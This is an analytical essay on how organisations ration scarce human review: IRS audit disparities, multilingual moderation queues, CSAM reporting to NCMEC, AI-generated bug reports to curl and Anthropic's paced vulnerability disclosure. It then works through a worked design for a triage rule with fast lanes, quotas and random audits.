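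Cutting the number of audits narrows the gap in percentage points but doesn't by itself make the selection fairer. If the IRS halved both rates in the first row of the table, the gap would fall from 1.96 points to 0.98, but Black claimants would still be audited at 2.9 times the rate of other claimants. In May 2025 TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of those it selects every year, and it was testing two new models, one of which focuses on business expenses.

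The agency has since lost many of the people who would carry out these plans. Its examination and collection staff shrank by about 27% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025 (Journal of Accountancy, *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*). The unit that audits refundable credits lost 86 of its 439 examiners (Accounting Today, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). The division for small businesses and self-employed people started no new audits from March 2025 to the end of that fiscal year because it was unsure what resources it would have (Taxgirl, 2026). Audits of business income need the most time and expertise, so a shortage of examiners makes it harder to move away from cheap mail audits.

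### Language coverage

Several of these mechanisms can affect cases in the same language at once. Suppose the imaginary service has nine million conversations a day in English and one million in a smaller language, with the same proportion of dangerous users in both. The detector works less well in the smaller language, and reviewers need a translation, which doubles their reading time.

| Quantity, per day | English | Smaller language |
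|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 90 | 10 |
| Share of real cases flagged | 90% | 50% |
| Real cases flagged | 81 | 5 |
| Share of harmless conversations flagged | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 9,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Minutes to read a flag | 10 | 20 |
| Real cases found in 100 hours of reading | about 5.4 | about 0.3 |

An hour spent on English flags finds about 18 times as many real cases as an hour spent on flags in the smaller language. If the service has no other information about each flag, ranking by value per minute will use up all the reviewers' time on English. The service will then get no verdicts in the smaller language to improve the detector with. If it blocks unread flags, innocent speakers of the smaller language will also be more than five times as likely as innocent English speakers to lose access.

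Hiring one speaker of the language would help, but someone who reviews for six hours a day, five days a week, covers only 18% of the week. A small team also keeps cases waiting longer than a large one at the same load. Machine translation would let the whole team share the work, but it might lose the slang or irony that distinguishes a threat from a joke.

Under Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms must report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, and how accurate their automated moderation is in each. Readers can't judge whether a language has enough moderators unless they also know how many cases arrive in it. The duty leaves out languages such as Arabic and Turkish, which many people in the EU speak. It also applies only to platforms, so OpenAI does not appear to have to publish these figures for ChatGPT, which is designated as a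 search engine.

### Too many cases of one kind

Rare kinds of cases are sometimes sent to people more often than common ones. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three learning-to-defer methods on four collections of images and text. In a collection of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. With a target of sending 10% of all cases to people, the methods sent between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. In a collection of tweets, the researchers removed most examples of one class from the training data, and that class's share of the deferred cases rose from about half to about 90%.

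Deferral helps with rare cases if the model has low confidence in them. In the missing chest tube example, the model makes mistakes with high confidence, so a rule that defers only low-confidence cases keeps those mistakes from reaching human reviewers.

Pesenti and colleagues then tested how an unbalanced set of cases affects the person who receives it. They kept 226 of 300 recruits after removing those who left the browser tab more than once. Each participant classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without being told whether their answers were right. Smooth galaxies made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the images, depending on the participant's group. The main measure was the share of images classified correctly.

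| Share of images that were smooth | Smooth images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

Participants also did worse on the other class when it was the majority. This is the opposite of the result in visual search, where people tend to miss the rare target. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix, and so began to doubt their answers after giving the same one many times in a row. They don't consider this proven, but in the unbalanced groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong. Fatigue is an unlikely cause because accuracy did not change over the session.

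The study tested kinds of galaxy, not groups of people or languages, and its participants were not experts. If the result carries over, it is another reason to expect wrongful refusals from reviewers who see few real threats. Telling reviewers what mix of cases to expect, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest, would take very few resources.

### Unequal risk and unequal measurement

A company could argue that unequal attention is fair if its rule prevents as much harm as its reviewers' time allows. Suppose its reviewers can read 100 cases, and 10% of one group's cases are real but only 2% of another's. Reading only the first group's cases would find ten real ones, while dividing the time equally would find six. Equal division would therefore leave four more people unprotected, and they could belong to either group.

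This argument depends on the rule doing what the company claims. If it does, reviewing the last cases that people read from each group should prevent about the same amount of harm per minute. Suppose all cases take equally long to read and all real cases are equally harmful, but just above the cut-off, 2% of English cases are real, compared with 6% in another language. Moving time from English to the other language would then prevent more harm, so the rule fails by the company's own standard. Comparing all the reviewed cases could mislead, because one group may have more extreme cases that raise its average.

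In the tax audits, the gap among EITC claimants was 1.96 percentage points, and it would still have been 1.08 points if the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed credits and by how much. For audits aimed at overclaimed credits, a little over half of the gap therefore reflected real differences in overclaiming. The rest had other causes, probably including prediction errors. Birth certificates for children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack details of the father, which makes an honest father's claim harder to verify. The IRS has since filled in many missing parental records, but TIGTA reports that gaps remain more common for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white ones.

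Even the 1.08 points reflect unequal risk only if audits should target overclaimed credits. If the aim is to find the most unpaid tax with a given number of audits, other claimants should be audited more often than Black claimants. Elzayn and colleagues also found that Black claimants were audited more often than others who had underreported similar amounts. The IRS could still argue that the cheap audits made the best use of a fixed budget, but it would then have to count the harm to taxpayers. Audits before a refund delay money that low-income families may need, and audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to.

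A group's higher risk may also be someone else's fault. The IRS says that dishonest tax preparers disproportionately serve low-income people, people of colour and people with limited English, which may contribute to these groups' higher audit rates. Auditing every client may find errors, but investigating the preparer could prevent more errors with less work, and would spare an audit for clients who did not know what was in their returns.

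In the language example, the service could measure the danger perfectly and still neglect cases in the smaller language because each takes twice as long to read. The extra time reflects whom the company has hired. A reviewer who speaks the language could read a case in ten minutes, which would double the value of each minute spent on it, even though the user's behaviour hadn't changed.

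## What happens when AI companies and AI tools fill other organisations' queues?

An AI company can shorten its own queue by passing cases to somebody else. If its software reports every suspicious image to the authorities, the company needs few reviewers, but the authorities also have limited staff and must work out which reports matter. This happens on a very large scale with child-abuse reports. OpenAI's police referrals over threats of violence, at about 200 a quarter, are few by comparison. Software maintainers face a similar problem now that AI tools can produce reports of security flaws in minutes.

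### From an AI company to the police

US law requires companies to report any suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement or child sex trafficking they become aware of. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that shares them with the police.

OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, and Anthropic made 15,079. OpenAI explains that several reports can concern the same user or the same image and that its total includes supplements to earlier reports, so the total doesn't show how many offenders or children were involved.

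The company sets the first priorities by deciding what to look for, how sure to be before reporting, and how much detail to include. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploads against databases of known images. Another 13% came from a classifier that looks for new material, which is more likely to show a child who is being abused now. When OpenAI finds evidence of continuing abuse, its staff investigate further and send NCMEC a supplement for priority handling, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*. A company can also check everything before it reports. Runway, which makes AI video tools, manually reviews all flagged content, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*. It made 516 reports in 2025.

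NCMEC then sorts the reports it receives, which numbered 21.3 million in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Its software recognises files that analysts have already labelled, so the analysts can concentrate on new ones. They record details such as a child's estimated age and whether there is violence. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports, or about one in 400, because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger. The companies had marked some of these as urgent, and NCMEC found others by reading chats and files.

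NCMEC also separates "referrals", which contain enough information for the police to act on, from "informational" reports, which contain too little or concern an image that many people have already reported. In 2025 it counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. That is two million more reports than it received, presumably because it counted some twice, so the exact share that the police could act on is unclear. If the double-counted reports fell into both categories, that share was between 79% and 88%. More than 10% of the reports from industry contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened, so it could not send them to a particular police force.

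A police unit makes the final choice about which reports to investigate. Most reports go abroad, but NCMEC traced 1.9 million to US states in 2025. If the country's 61 task forces for internet crimes against children shared these equally, each would receive about 85 a day. Officers can choose how to sort their queue in NCMEC's case-management tool, but only by information that the company or NCMEC has supplied.

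### Two reports that look the same

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, studied this system in 2024, before AI companies were sending as many reports as they do now. It interviewed 66 people from industry, government and civil society. Officers said they had too many reports and could not tell which ones to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a person who had uploaded a single abusive image. One investigation would lead nowhere and the other would find that the uploader was abusing a child, but officers could not have told the two cases apart from the reports.

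Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because an image alone may reveal little about the person who uploaded it. But the researchers also found that companies often left out useful details. For example, a company might not say whether an employee had looked at the image. If nobody had, the police might need a warrant to open the file. A company that saves a minute by skipping human review can therefore add much more than a minute to an officer's work.

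The study found that only 5% to 8% of reports led to arrests, according to OODA Loop's *AI is about to make the online child sex abuse problem much* (2024), which summarises press coverage. The other reports weren't necessarily false, since several may concern one person and some offenders are impossible to trace. The study attributed the low rate to shortages of money and staff, legal constraints, and failures in how people reported, prioritised and investigated cases. Alex Stamos, who co-wrote the study, feared that AI-generated images would "bury the actual sexual abuse content" and take officers away from children who needed rescue.

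### Reports linked to generative AI

NCMEC linked 1.5 million of its 2025 reports, about 7%, to generative AI. Very few of them involved someone who had made or kept an AI-generated image. The table combines Amazon's total with NCMEC's breakdown of the other reports, from *Generative AI (GAI)*.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse images in AI training data, from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
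| Abuse images in training data, from other companies | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate them from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI tools to abuse files, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 200,000 |

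Nearly three-quarters of the AI-linked reports came from Amazon and contained no information that would help the police find an offender or a victim. Amazon was right to search its training data, and the law requires it to report what it finds. But a report that gave an image's web address would at least have let NCMEC ask the host to remove the image. Half of the remaining AI-linked reports did not explain how anyone had used AI. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave a lower figure of 133,000 for these in March, so the classification may still be changing.

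NCMEC also does much of the labelling that companies could do. Since October 2023 its form has let companies mark a file as AI-generated. From 2023 to 2025 companies marked about 11,000 files, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. This label affects how urgently the police treat a case, because a wholly invented child does not need rescuing. (Many AI-made images do show real children, and NCMEC knows of more than 275 victims.)

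Publicity may lead companies to send more useful reports. NCMEC lists 12 companies that each made at least 100 reports in 2025, more than half of which lacked enough information to locate the offence. The list includes Amazon AI Services, the chatbot company Character Technologies, Invoke AI and Elon Musk's X.AI, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. By early 2026 NCMEC had seen significant improvements from Amazon AI Services, X.AI and the dating app Grindr. In April, OpenAI proposed that companies include users' prompts in their reports, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*. Prompts could show what a user intended, but officers would have more to read.

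### How a more precise classifier acts like extra staff

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for abuse in images, including images that aren't in any database. It gives each image a risk score so that reviewers can decide which to examine first, and it separately flags images that AI may have generated. Vetted organisations can use it for free.

OpenAI compared its new classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* also describes this as an early internal evaluation, but The Indian Express (2026)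 attributes the figure to tests with partners.

Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be real. If a team has more flags than it can read and takes them in no particular order, then

real cases found = flags read × precision.

Doubling precision therefore helps as much as doubling the number of reviewers. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive (an invented figure), and the team could examine 520.

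| | Old tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
| Abusive images among them | 200 | 200 |
| Precision | 20% | 38% |
| Abusive images found in 520 reviews | 104 | 200 |

To find all 200 with the old tool, the team would have to examine all 1,000 images, which would take 92% more staff. If the team already had enough staff, the new classifier would find no more abuse but would save 480 reviews. It would also spare reviewers from looking at some images, which matters because the work is distressing.

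The comparison leaves out abuse that both tools miss. The tools may also find roughly the same number of abusive images but different ones. The new classifier might catch 30 that the old one missed and miss 30 that the old one caught, and the 30 it misses might all be of one kind. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* argues that teams need to know error rates for AI-generated images, video, and people of different genders and skin tones. Without these rates, a team may set the wrong threshold or assign its reviewers to the wrong images.

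Partners' results varied, partly because they measured different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were new abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, but this figure doesn't measure how often its flags are right.

People still have to review the classifier's results, and OpenAI will not give the tool to individual developers without training in this kind of review, according to UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*. Better detection could also lengthen NCMEC's queue. If more companies find new images, NCMEC's analysts will have to review them because its software will not recognise them. The analysts review each new image at least three times before adding it to the list that companies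 use for matching.

OpenAI also plans to give AI tools to specialist police child-safety units in the US. The tools would search long chat logs, suggest links between cases and build timelines that cite the original material. They could shorten each investigation, but an officer would have to check the suggested links before relying on them.

### Software flaws

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program usually reports it privately to the maintainers, who look after its code. The maintainers then have to work out whether the flaw is real, how much damage it could do and how to fix it. A person with an AI tool can write a convincing report in minutes, but an expert may need hours to check it. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers.

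One such program is curl, which transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, paying people who found real flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15% of reports used to be right, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. The maintainers had to read at least 20 reports on average to find one real flaw, up from about seven. Stenberg blamed much of the fall on poor AI-generated reports. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026, which he hoped would remove the incentive to send unchecked reports.

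A few months later he said that the worthless reports had largely stopped, but that good reports, most of them made with AI's help, were arriving faster than ever. The end of the payments and better AI models may each have contributed to the change. More accurate reports did not solve the shortage of maintainers. Maintainers can close a false report once they have disproved it, but for a real one they must also write, test and release a fix.

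Public databases have a different job. The National Vulnerability Database, which the US standards agency NIST runs, takes published flaws and adds a severity score and a list of affected products. Companies use this information to decide what to fix first. The number of published flaws more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, for several reasons besides AI, and NIST could not keep up. In April 2026 it announced that it would give priority to three groups:

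- flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in software that the government classes as critical

Other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST does not schedule them for analysis. A flaw in a program that only hospitals use could therefore remain without a score from NIST, and a hospital that sorts its repairs by those scores might overlook it. People can ask NIST to analyse a particular flaw, which helps those who already know that it matters.

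AI companies can hold back reports to protect maintainers. In April 2026, Anthropic said that fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found by its model Claude Mythos Preview had been completely repaired. It had professional reviewers check the most serious findings before sending them out, so that maintainers would not receive more than they could handle. The backlog therefore sat partly with Anthropic, which had the money to hire more reviewers. While a report waits, the software remains unsafe, and an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw.

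### The incentive to send too much

Suppose there is a probability p that a report is real. Reporting it costs the sender F and costs the receiver R in review time. If it is real, it is worth B to society, and the sender would lose L by staying silent. A sender who considers only its own costs reports when

p × L > F,

but the report is worth making only when

p × B > F + R.

With invented values of 1,000 for both L and B, 1 for F and 50 for R, the sender reports anything with a chance above 0.1%, but only reports with a chance above 5.1% are worth making. On average, each report in between takes more of the receiver's resources than it is worth. When the receiver's queue is full, R must also include the value of the other cases that go unread as a result, which raises the 5.1% threshold further.

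For child abuse, L includes legal penalties. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. The law largely protects companies from being sued over the reports they make, and it doesn't fine them for vague ones. In a bug bounty, L is the reward the finder would miss by not reporting, so curl's decision reduced L without making reports harder to send.

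A low threshold can still be right. A report might end the abuse of a child, so B could be very large. If it were 100,000, any report with a chance above about 0.05% would be worth sending. Reports would also be much less of a burden if the sender made them easier to sort. If each check took five minutes (an invented figure), checking all of OpenAI's reports from the first half of 2026 would take about ten reviewers working six hours a day, every day. Checking the flags that never became reports would take more, but a large AI company can afford this far more easily than a police unit can.

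Charging companies for bad reports would be risky, however, because they could avoid the charges by searching less. The law requires them to report abuse they know about, but not to search for it. Using NCMEC's list of known images, for example, is voluntary, and only 78 companies had chosen to do so by the end of 2025.

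## How should a triage rule be designed?

A company that keeps its flagged cases instead of passing them on has to choose the order in which to review them. Doctors have argued about similar choices for decades because donated organs and intensive-care beds are also scarce. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) assess eight principles for making such choices in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*. Four ways of ordering a review queue closely resemble principles among those eight.

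### Four orders

A worst-harm-first rule starts with the case that would be most serious if the flag were right, as emergency rooms treat the sickest patient first. Most people feel bound to rescue someone in mortal danger, and a company would struggle to explain why its staff were reading about a scam while a threat of mass murder lay unread. Persad and colleagues nevertheless reject treating the sickest first when a shortage is lasting. That approach ignores how much the treatment will help, and a patient who is slowly getting worse has to wait until his condition is an emergency. A user gradually sinking into a delusion would similarly have to wait until the case became severe.

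Reading the cases with the greatest benefit per minute prevents the most harm in the time available. Persad and colleagues consider benefit relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't account for who receives it. A review desk that chose cases only by benefit per minute could leave speakers of a small language with almost no protection.

First come, first served needs no estimates. Persad and colleagues object that people with money, information and transport reach the front of a queue sooner. This matters more for appeals, which people have to know how to make, than for flags, because software sets the time a flag arrives. The bigger problem for flags is overload, since the imaginary service receives 10,090 a day and reads 720. On the 30th day, its reviewers would be reading flags from the third day.

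A lottery gives every case an equal chance and is hard to corrupt, but it ignores everything known about the cases. Persad and colleagues would keep it as one part of a larger system. *Lottery or Triage?* reports that a widely cited article from the COVID-19 pandemic recommended random selection among patients with similar prospects. In *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, members of the public disliked random selection. They initially preferred first come, first served, but reconsidered when they thought about who gets to hospital first.

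Four invented cases show how much the orders can differ. A review's benefit is the harm multiplied by the chance that the review prevents it.

| Case | Arrived | Harm | Chance that a review prevents it | Minutes | Benefit | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mass attack, from an account that is hard to trace | Third | 1,000 | 0.2% | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |
| B: stalking a former partner | Fourth | 100 | 6% | 20 | 6 | 0.3 |
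| C: scam aimed at pensioners | Second | 20 | 20% | 20 | 4 | 0.2 |
| D: abusive messages to a colleague | First | 5 | 10% | 20 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

A reviewer has 40 minutes and skips any case that no longer fits.

| Principle | Order | Cases read | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm first | A, B, C, D | A | 2 |
| Greatest benefit per minute | B, C, A, D | B and C | 10 |
| First come, first served | D, C, A, B | D and C | 4.5 |
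| Lottery | Any | A, or two of the others | 5.75 on average |

Ranking by benefit wins easily, but its lead depends on the estimated 0.2% chance for case A. If the true chance were 1.2%, reading A alone would bring a benefit of 12 and beat reading B and C. Software is unlikely to estimate such a small chance to within a factor of six, which is a reason to give the most serious threats some protection from the ranking.

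Kerstein and Bognar (2010), in *Complete Lives in the Balance*, make a related criticism of Persad and colleagues, arguing that other considerations can outweigh how badly off somebody is now without making it irrelevant. They also object that the five-principle system Persad and colleagues recommend gives no guidance in many cases where the principles conflict. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010), in *Standing By Our Principles*, reply that they offered a framework, not a formula, and that any formula will produce surprising results. For example, the formula Kerstein and Bognar suggest would save 80 people for a week each rather than two people for 30 years each.

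A company has to decide exactly how to balance these considerations, because its software needs an exact rule for choosing the next case. It can do this by giving each consideration a fixed number of reviews and working out how much of its oversight resources those reviews would use.

### Building the rule

Suppose every review at the imaginary service takes ten minutes and every real case is equally harmful. The service lets unread cases continue unless it has suspended the account. Ranking flags by value per minute then mostly means ranking them by how likely they are to be real. The table shows an invented result.

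| Place in the ranking | Flags | Real cases | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| 301–720 | 420 | 21 | 5% |
| 721–2,000 | 1,280 | 13 | 1% |
| 2,001–10,090 | 8,090 | 20 | 0.25% |

If the service reads the top 720 flags, it finds 57 of the 90 real cases, compared with about six if it chooses flags by lottery. For each review it uses for anything else, it leaves a flag near the bottom of the top 720 unread and misses an average of 0.05 real cases.

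The first addition is a fast lane for flagged conversations that contain a threat with a deadline, such as a named day or event in the next 48 hours. Suppose 40 flags a day qualify, and 30 of them already rank in the top 720. Reading the other ten leaves ten high-ranked flags unread, which loses an average of half a real case a day.

The main benefit is speed, which depends on when the reviewers work. If they spread their shifts evenly over the day and night, five are reading at any time, and together they finish a case every two minutes on average. Fast-lane cases use only 6% of the capacity, so a new one seldom has another ahead of it and waits a little over two minutes. If all 20 reviewers work the same six hours, three-quarters of the deadline cases arrive when nobody is there, and the average wait is nearly seven hours. Spreading the shifts doesn't reduce the number of reviews, but it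 requires people to work at night.

**Waiting time.** The second addition is to raise the priority of accounts suspended pending review the longer they wait. Suppose the service suspends 50 accounts a day, and 30 of them rank high enough to be reviewed the same day. Reviewers might never reach the other 20. If their priority doubles every day, an account that starts at an eighth of the review cut-off reaches it after three days. Reviewing 20 of these accounts a day leaves 20 high-ranked flags unread and misses one real case, but it returns most of the 20 accounts to innocent users.

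John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, argue that waiting has no moral weight in itself, but that among people in similar circumstances, serving whoever has waited longest is efficient and nearly as fair as a lottery with equal chances. They also argue that shoppers resent someone who pushes in with two items, but accept an express checkout that has the same effect, because the queue-jumper breaks rules that everyone else is following. A suspended user could accept a fast lane for the same reason, provided that the service had announced it.

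Raising the priority of every unread flag would not help in a queue this overloaded. If the service doubled each unread flag's score daily for three days, the score needed for a review would also rise eightfold, so reviewers would read the same flags as before, many of them up to three days later.

**Minimum shares.** The third addition is a minimum share of reviews for languages and case types that the software scores unreliably. Suppose there are four such groups, and the service reviews ten flags a day from each that the ranking would leave unread. It picks these flags at random because it doesn't trust their scores. With 40 fewer reviews for other flags, it misses two real cases a day among them.

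Such quotas may waste scarce attention. If the scores are right and only about 0.35% of a group's flags are real, a month of its reviews will find one real case and miss 15 that reviews elsewhere would have found. If 5% are real, the month's reviews will find 15, which offsets the 15 missed elsewhere. The service can tell these two results apart after 300 reviews, so it should give each quota an end date and then enlarge it, shrink it or correct the scores. A company might still keep a small quota that misses some real cases overall, so that no group of people goes permanently unprotected. It should then state the loss and defend it as a matter of fairness.

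**Random audit slice.** The last addition is a random audit slice of 72 flags from those that the rest of the rule leaves unread. Using reviews this way means missing 3.6 real cases a day that the service would otherwise find, while the slice finds about 0.3. This is the largest loss from any of the additions, but without the slice the service would have no reliable way of knowing how many real cases lie below the cut-off. The slice can't replace the minimum shares, because a group with 200 flags a day would get only one or two of the 72 reviews.

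| Part of the rule | Reviews a day | High-ranked flags left unread | Real cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lane | 40 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Suspended accounts that have waited | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Minimum shares | 40 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Random audit slice | 72 | 72 | 3.6 |
| Ranking by value per minute | 548 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 720 | 142 | 7.1 |

Allowing for the few real cases among the extra flags, the complete rule finds about 50 of the 90 real cases, seven fewer than ranking alone. On an average day, a reviewer's 36 cases include two from the fast lane, one suspended account, two from the minimum shares and three or four from the audit slice. The other 27 or so come from the top of the ranking. Four more reviewers could read all 142 displaced flags, so a company that doesn't want to find fewer real cases can calculate exactly what it would cost to keep the additions and still read every displaced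 flag.

### Publishing the rule

If the service publishes this rule, people may exploit it. Persad and colleagues give examples from American organ allocation, where some transplant centres misrepresented how ill their patients were and well-off patients joined several waiting lists. They still think allocation rules must be public, because people have no reason to accept a decision as fair if they can't find out how it was made.

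The risk of publishing a review desk's triage rule depends on which details the company reveals. Someone planning an attack could read about the fast lane and leave the date out of his prompt, but he might do that anyway. A list of the phrases that trigger the detector would help him much more. The company can therefore keep the phrases and score thresholds secret while publishing the parts of the rule, the number of reviews for each, the target times and the default actions. Suspended users need to know how long a review should take, and that information doesn't help an attacker write a prompt that evades the detector.

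Flooding is harder to prevent. Someone with 720 automated accounts could send 720 false threats for tomorrow and use up a whole day's reviews. The service could treat accounts that appear to be linked as one case. It could also cap the fast lane at, say, 120 reviews a day and rank the cases when more than 120 qualify. The cap could delay the review of a genuine threat, but without it a flood would delay every case outside the fast lane.

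The lottery parts are the hardest to manipulate, since nobody can know which flags the service will draw. But they won't deter many attackers, because a flag below the cut-off has less than a 1% chance of entering the audit slice.

### When the queue is full

However well the service orders its flags, it leaves about 9,370 a day unread, and about 40 of those are real. It can choose among four default actions for the unread flags.

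| Default action | If the flag is real | If the flag is false | Who bears most of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The harm may go ahead | Nothing happens | People whom the user harms, including the user |
| Block | The user loses the service's help | The user loses access | Innocent users |
| Restrict some features | The user loses the riskiest help | The user loses part of the service | Innocent users who need those features |
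| Delay with notice | The harm may start later | The user waits | Innocent users with urgent work |

Whether to allow or block depends partly on which mistake the company can undo. Let p be the chance that the flag is real, H the harm if it is, and W the loss from a wrongful block. If the company can later undo a share a of the harm and a share b of the loss from a wrongful block, allowing is better when

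p × H × (1 − a) < (1 − p) × W × (1 − b).

If an unread flag has p = 0.4%, H = 500 and W = 1, and appeals can undo half of the loss from a wrongful block (b = 0.5), the expected loss from blocking is about 0.5. If the harm is a theft and the company can recover 90% of the money, the expected loss from allowing is 0.2, so allowing is better. If the harm is permanent, the expected loss from allowing is 2, and the service should block. A wrongful block can also have permanent effects, for example when a student misses an exam deadline, and b should then be close to zero.

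Restricting features is often better than both. If turning off file uploads and code execution removes 90% of the danger and 10% of the usefulness, the average loss when the harm is permanent is 0.2 from the remaining danger plus 0.1 from the lost usefulness, or 0.3. This works well when a user seems to be building malicious software, because most of the danger comes from what the system can do for them.

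Delay is the natural choice for an irreversible action that can wait, such as an AI agent's request to delete a database. It works only if the company sets aside enough reviews to clear the delayed cases. Otherwise the wait keeps growing, and the company is in effect refusing requests while telling users that it hasn't decided. The notice to the user should therefore give a date by which someone will decide.

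None of the four default actions does much about a user who already has a gun and a plan. Blocking him may remove the only warning, and restricting features won't stop him. Cases like this need a reader, which is the main argument for putting them in the fast lane even when many turn out to be fiction.

### Staff, detector or volume

If too many cases need a person, no way of ordering them will be enough. Wang and Rachev find the limit by comparing staff capacity with a minimum safe workload, the average number of cases per minute that are too risky to leave to software under the company's own safety standard. If that workload exceeds capacity, the company has to add staff or turn work away before it enters the system.

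Below that limit, adjusting the threshold can help a lot. In Wang and Rachev's simulation of a moderation queue with five reviewers, the rate of severe errors was 41% with a fixed threshold, 4.7% with one that moved with the backlog, and 2.5% with one that also responded to changes in the software's reliability. The fixed threshold was a weak baseline, because it left an average of only 0.22 cases with the reviewers, who must have been idle nearly all the time. The simulation also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, and the paper gives their capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, although five reviewers at its stated rate of 1.2 each would handle only six.

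Suppose the imaginary service requires a person to read every flag with a chance of about 1% or more of being real. In the invented ranking, those are the top 2,000 flags, nearly three times as many as the service can review.

- More staff: the service would need 56 reviewers instead of 20. The first four would find about seven more real cases a day by reading the flags that the additions displaced. After that, each new reviewer would find about one every three days.
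- A better detector: the top 2,000 flags contain 70 real cases and 1,930 harmless ones. Halving the harmless ones would leave 1,035 flags, which 29 reviewers could read.
- Less volume: if flags rise and fall with traffic, the service would have to cut its traffic by 64%.

Hiring more reviewers makes most sense while the current ones are still finding many real cases just above the cut-off. When nearly everything they read there is harmless, improving the detector is likely to help more. Both take months, but a company can limit volume the same day, so limiting volume is the right first response to a surge. A chatbot company could delay a new feature that produces many of the flags, or run fewer agents at once until the reviewers catch up, though none would willingly turn away 64% of its users. Limits are easiest to justify when the company controls the volume and each extra output makes work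 for somebody else.

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software is one example. The company's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, commits it to submitting reports at a rate that maintainers can absorb. Before sending a large number to one project, Anthropic tries to agree on a sustainable pace with the maintainers. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting are exempt from this pacing and have a seven-day target for a fix or other protection.

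The numbers show that the limit applies to what Anthropic sends, not to what its models find. The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures come from the programme's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
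| Not reviewed by those firms | 21,119 | 31,590 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

Outside reviews more than tripled, but the backlog of unreviewed findings still grew by about 10,500. The models added roughly 91 possible flaws a day and the firms reviewed 27, so the firms would have had to work more than three times as fast to keep the backlog from growing. Part of the growth could come from wider counting, because the later total covers several Claude models and the earlier one may have covered only Mythos Preview. A better detector would help little, because 94% of the findings the firms reviewed were real. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step and says many confirmed flaws are still unreported for lack of capacity.

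Anthropic could also have slowed its search for flaws, but a longer list lets reviewers start with the most serious ones. Unless someone steals the list, an unreported flaw on it is no more dangerous to the public than one nobody has found. An unread threat is different, because the person who made it may act before anyone reads it. A chatbot company therefore can't use Anthropic's backlog to justify its own backlog of unread flags.

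It is less clear whether maintainers can keep up with the reports. By November they had fixed only 12% of the reported flaws, although fixes lag behind reports. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without the outside firms' check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. If 5.8% of these unchecked reports were false, the same rate as among the findings the firms reviewed, maintainers received nearly 190 false reports.

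The policy also puts new pressure on maintainers. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details publicly with defenders after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days if it isn't, or sooner if a fix is ready. The previous deadline was 90 days. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. Faster publication helps people protect themselves, but a volunteer who gets the same number of reports will have about a third as long to fix each serious flaw.

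## How can anyone check what a triage rule leaves out?

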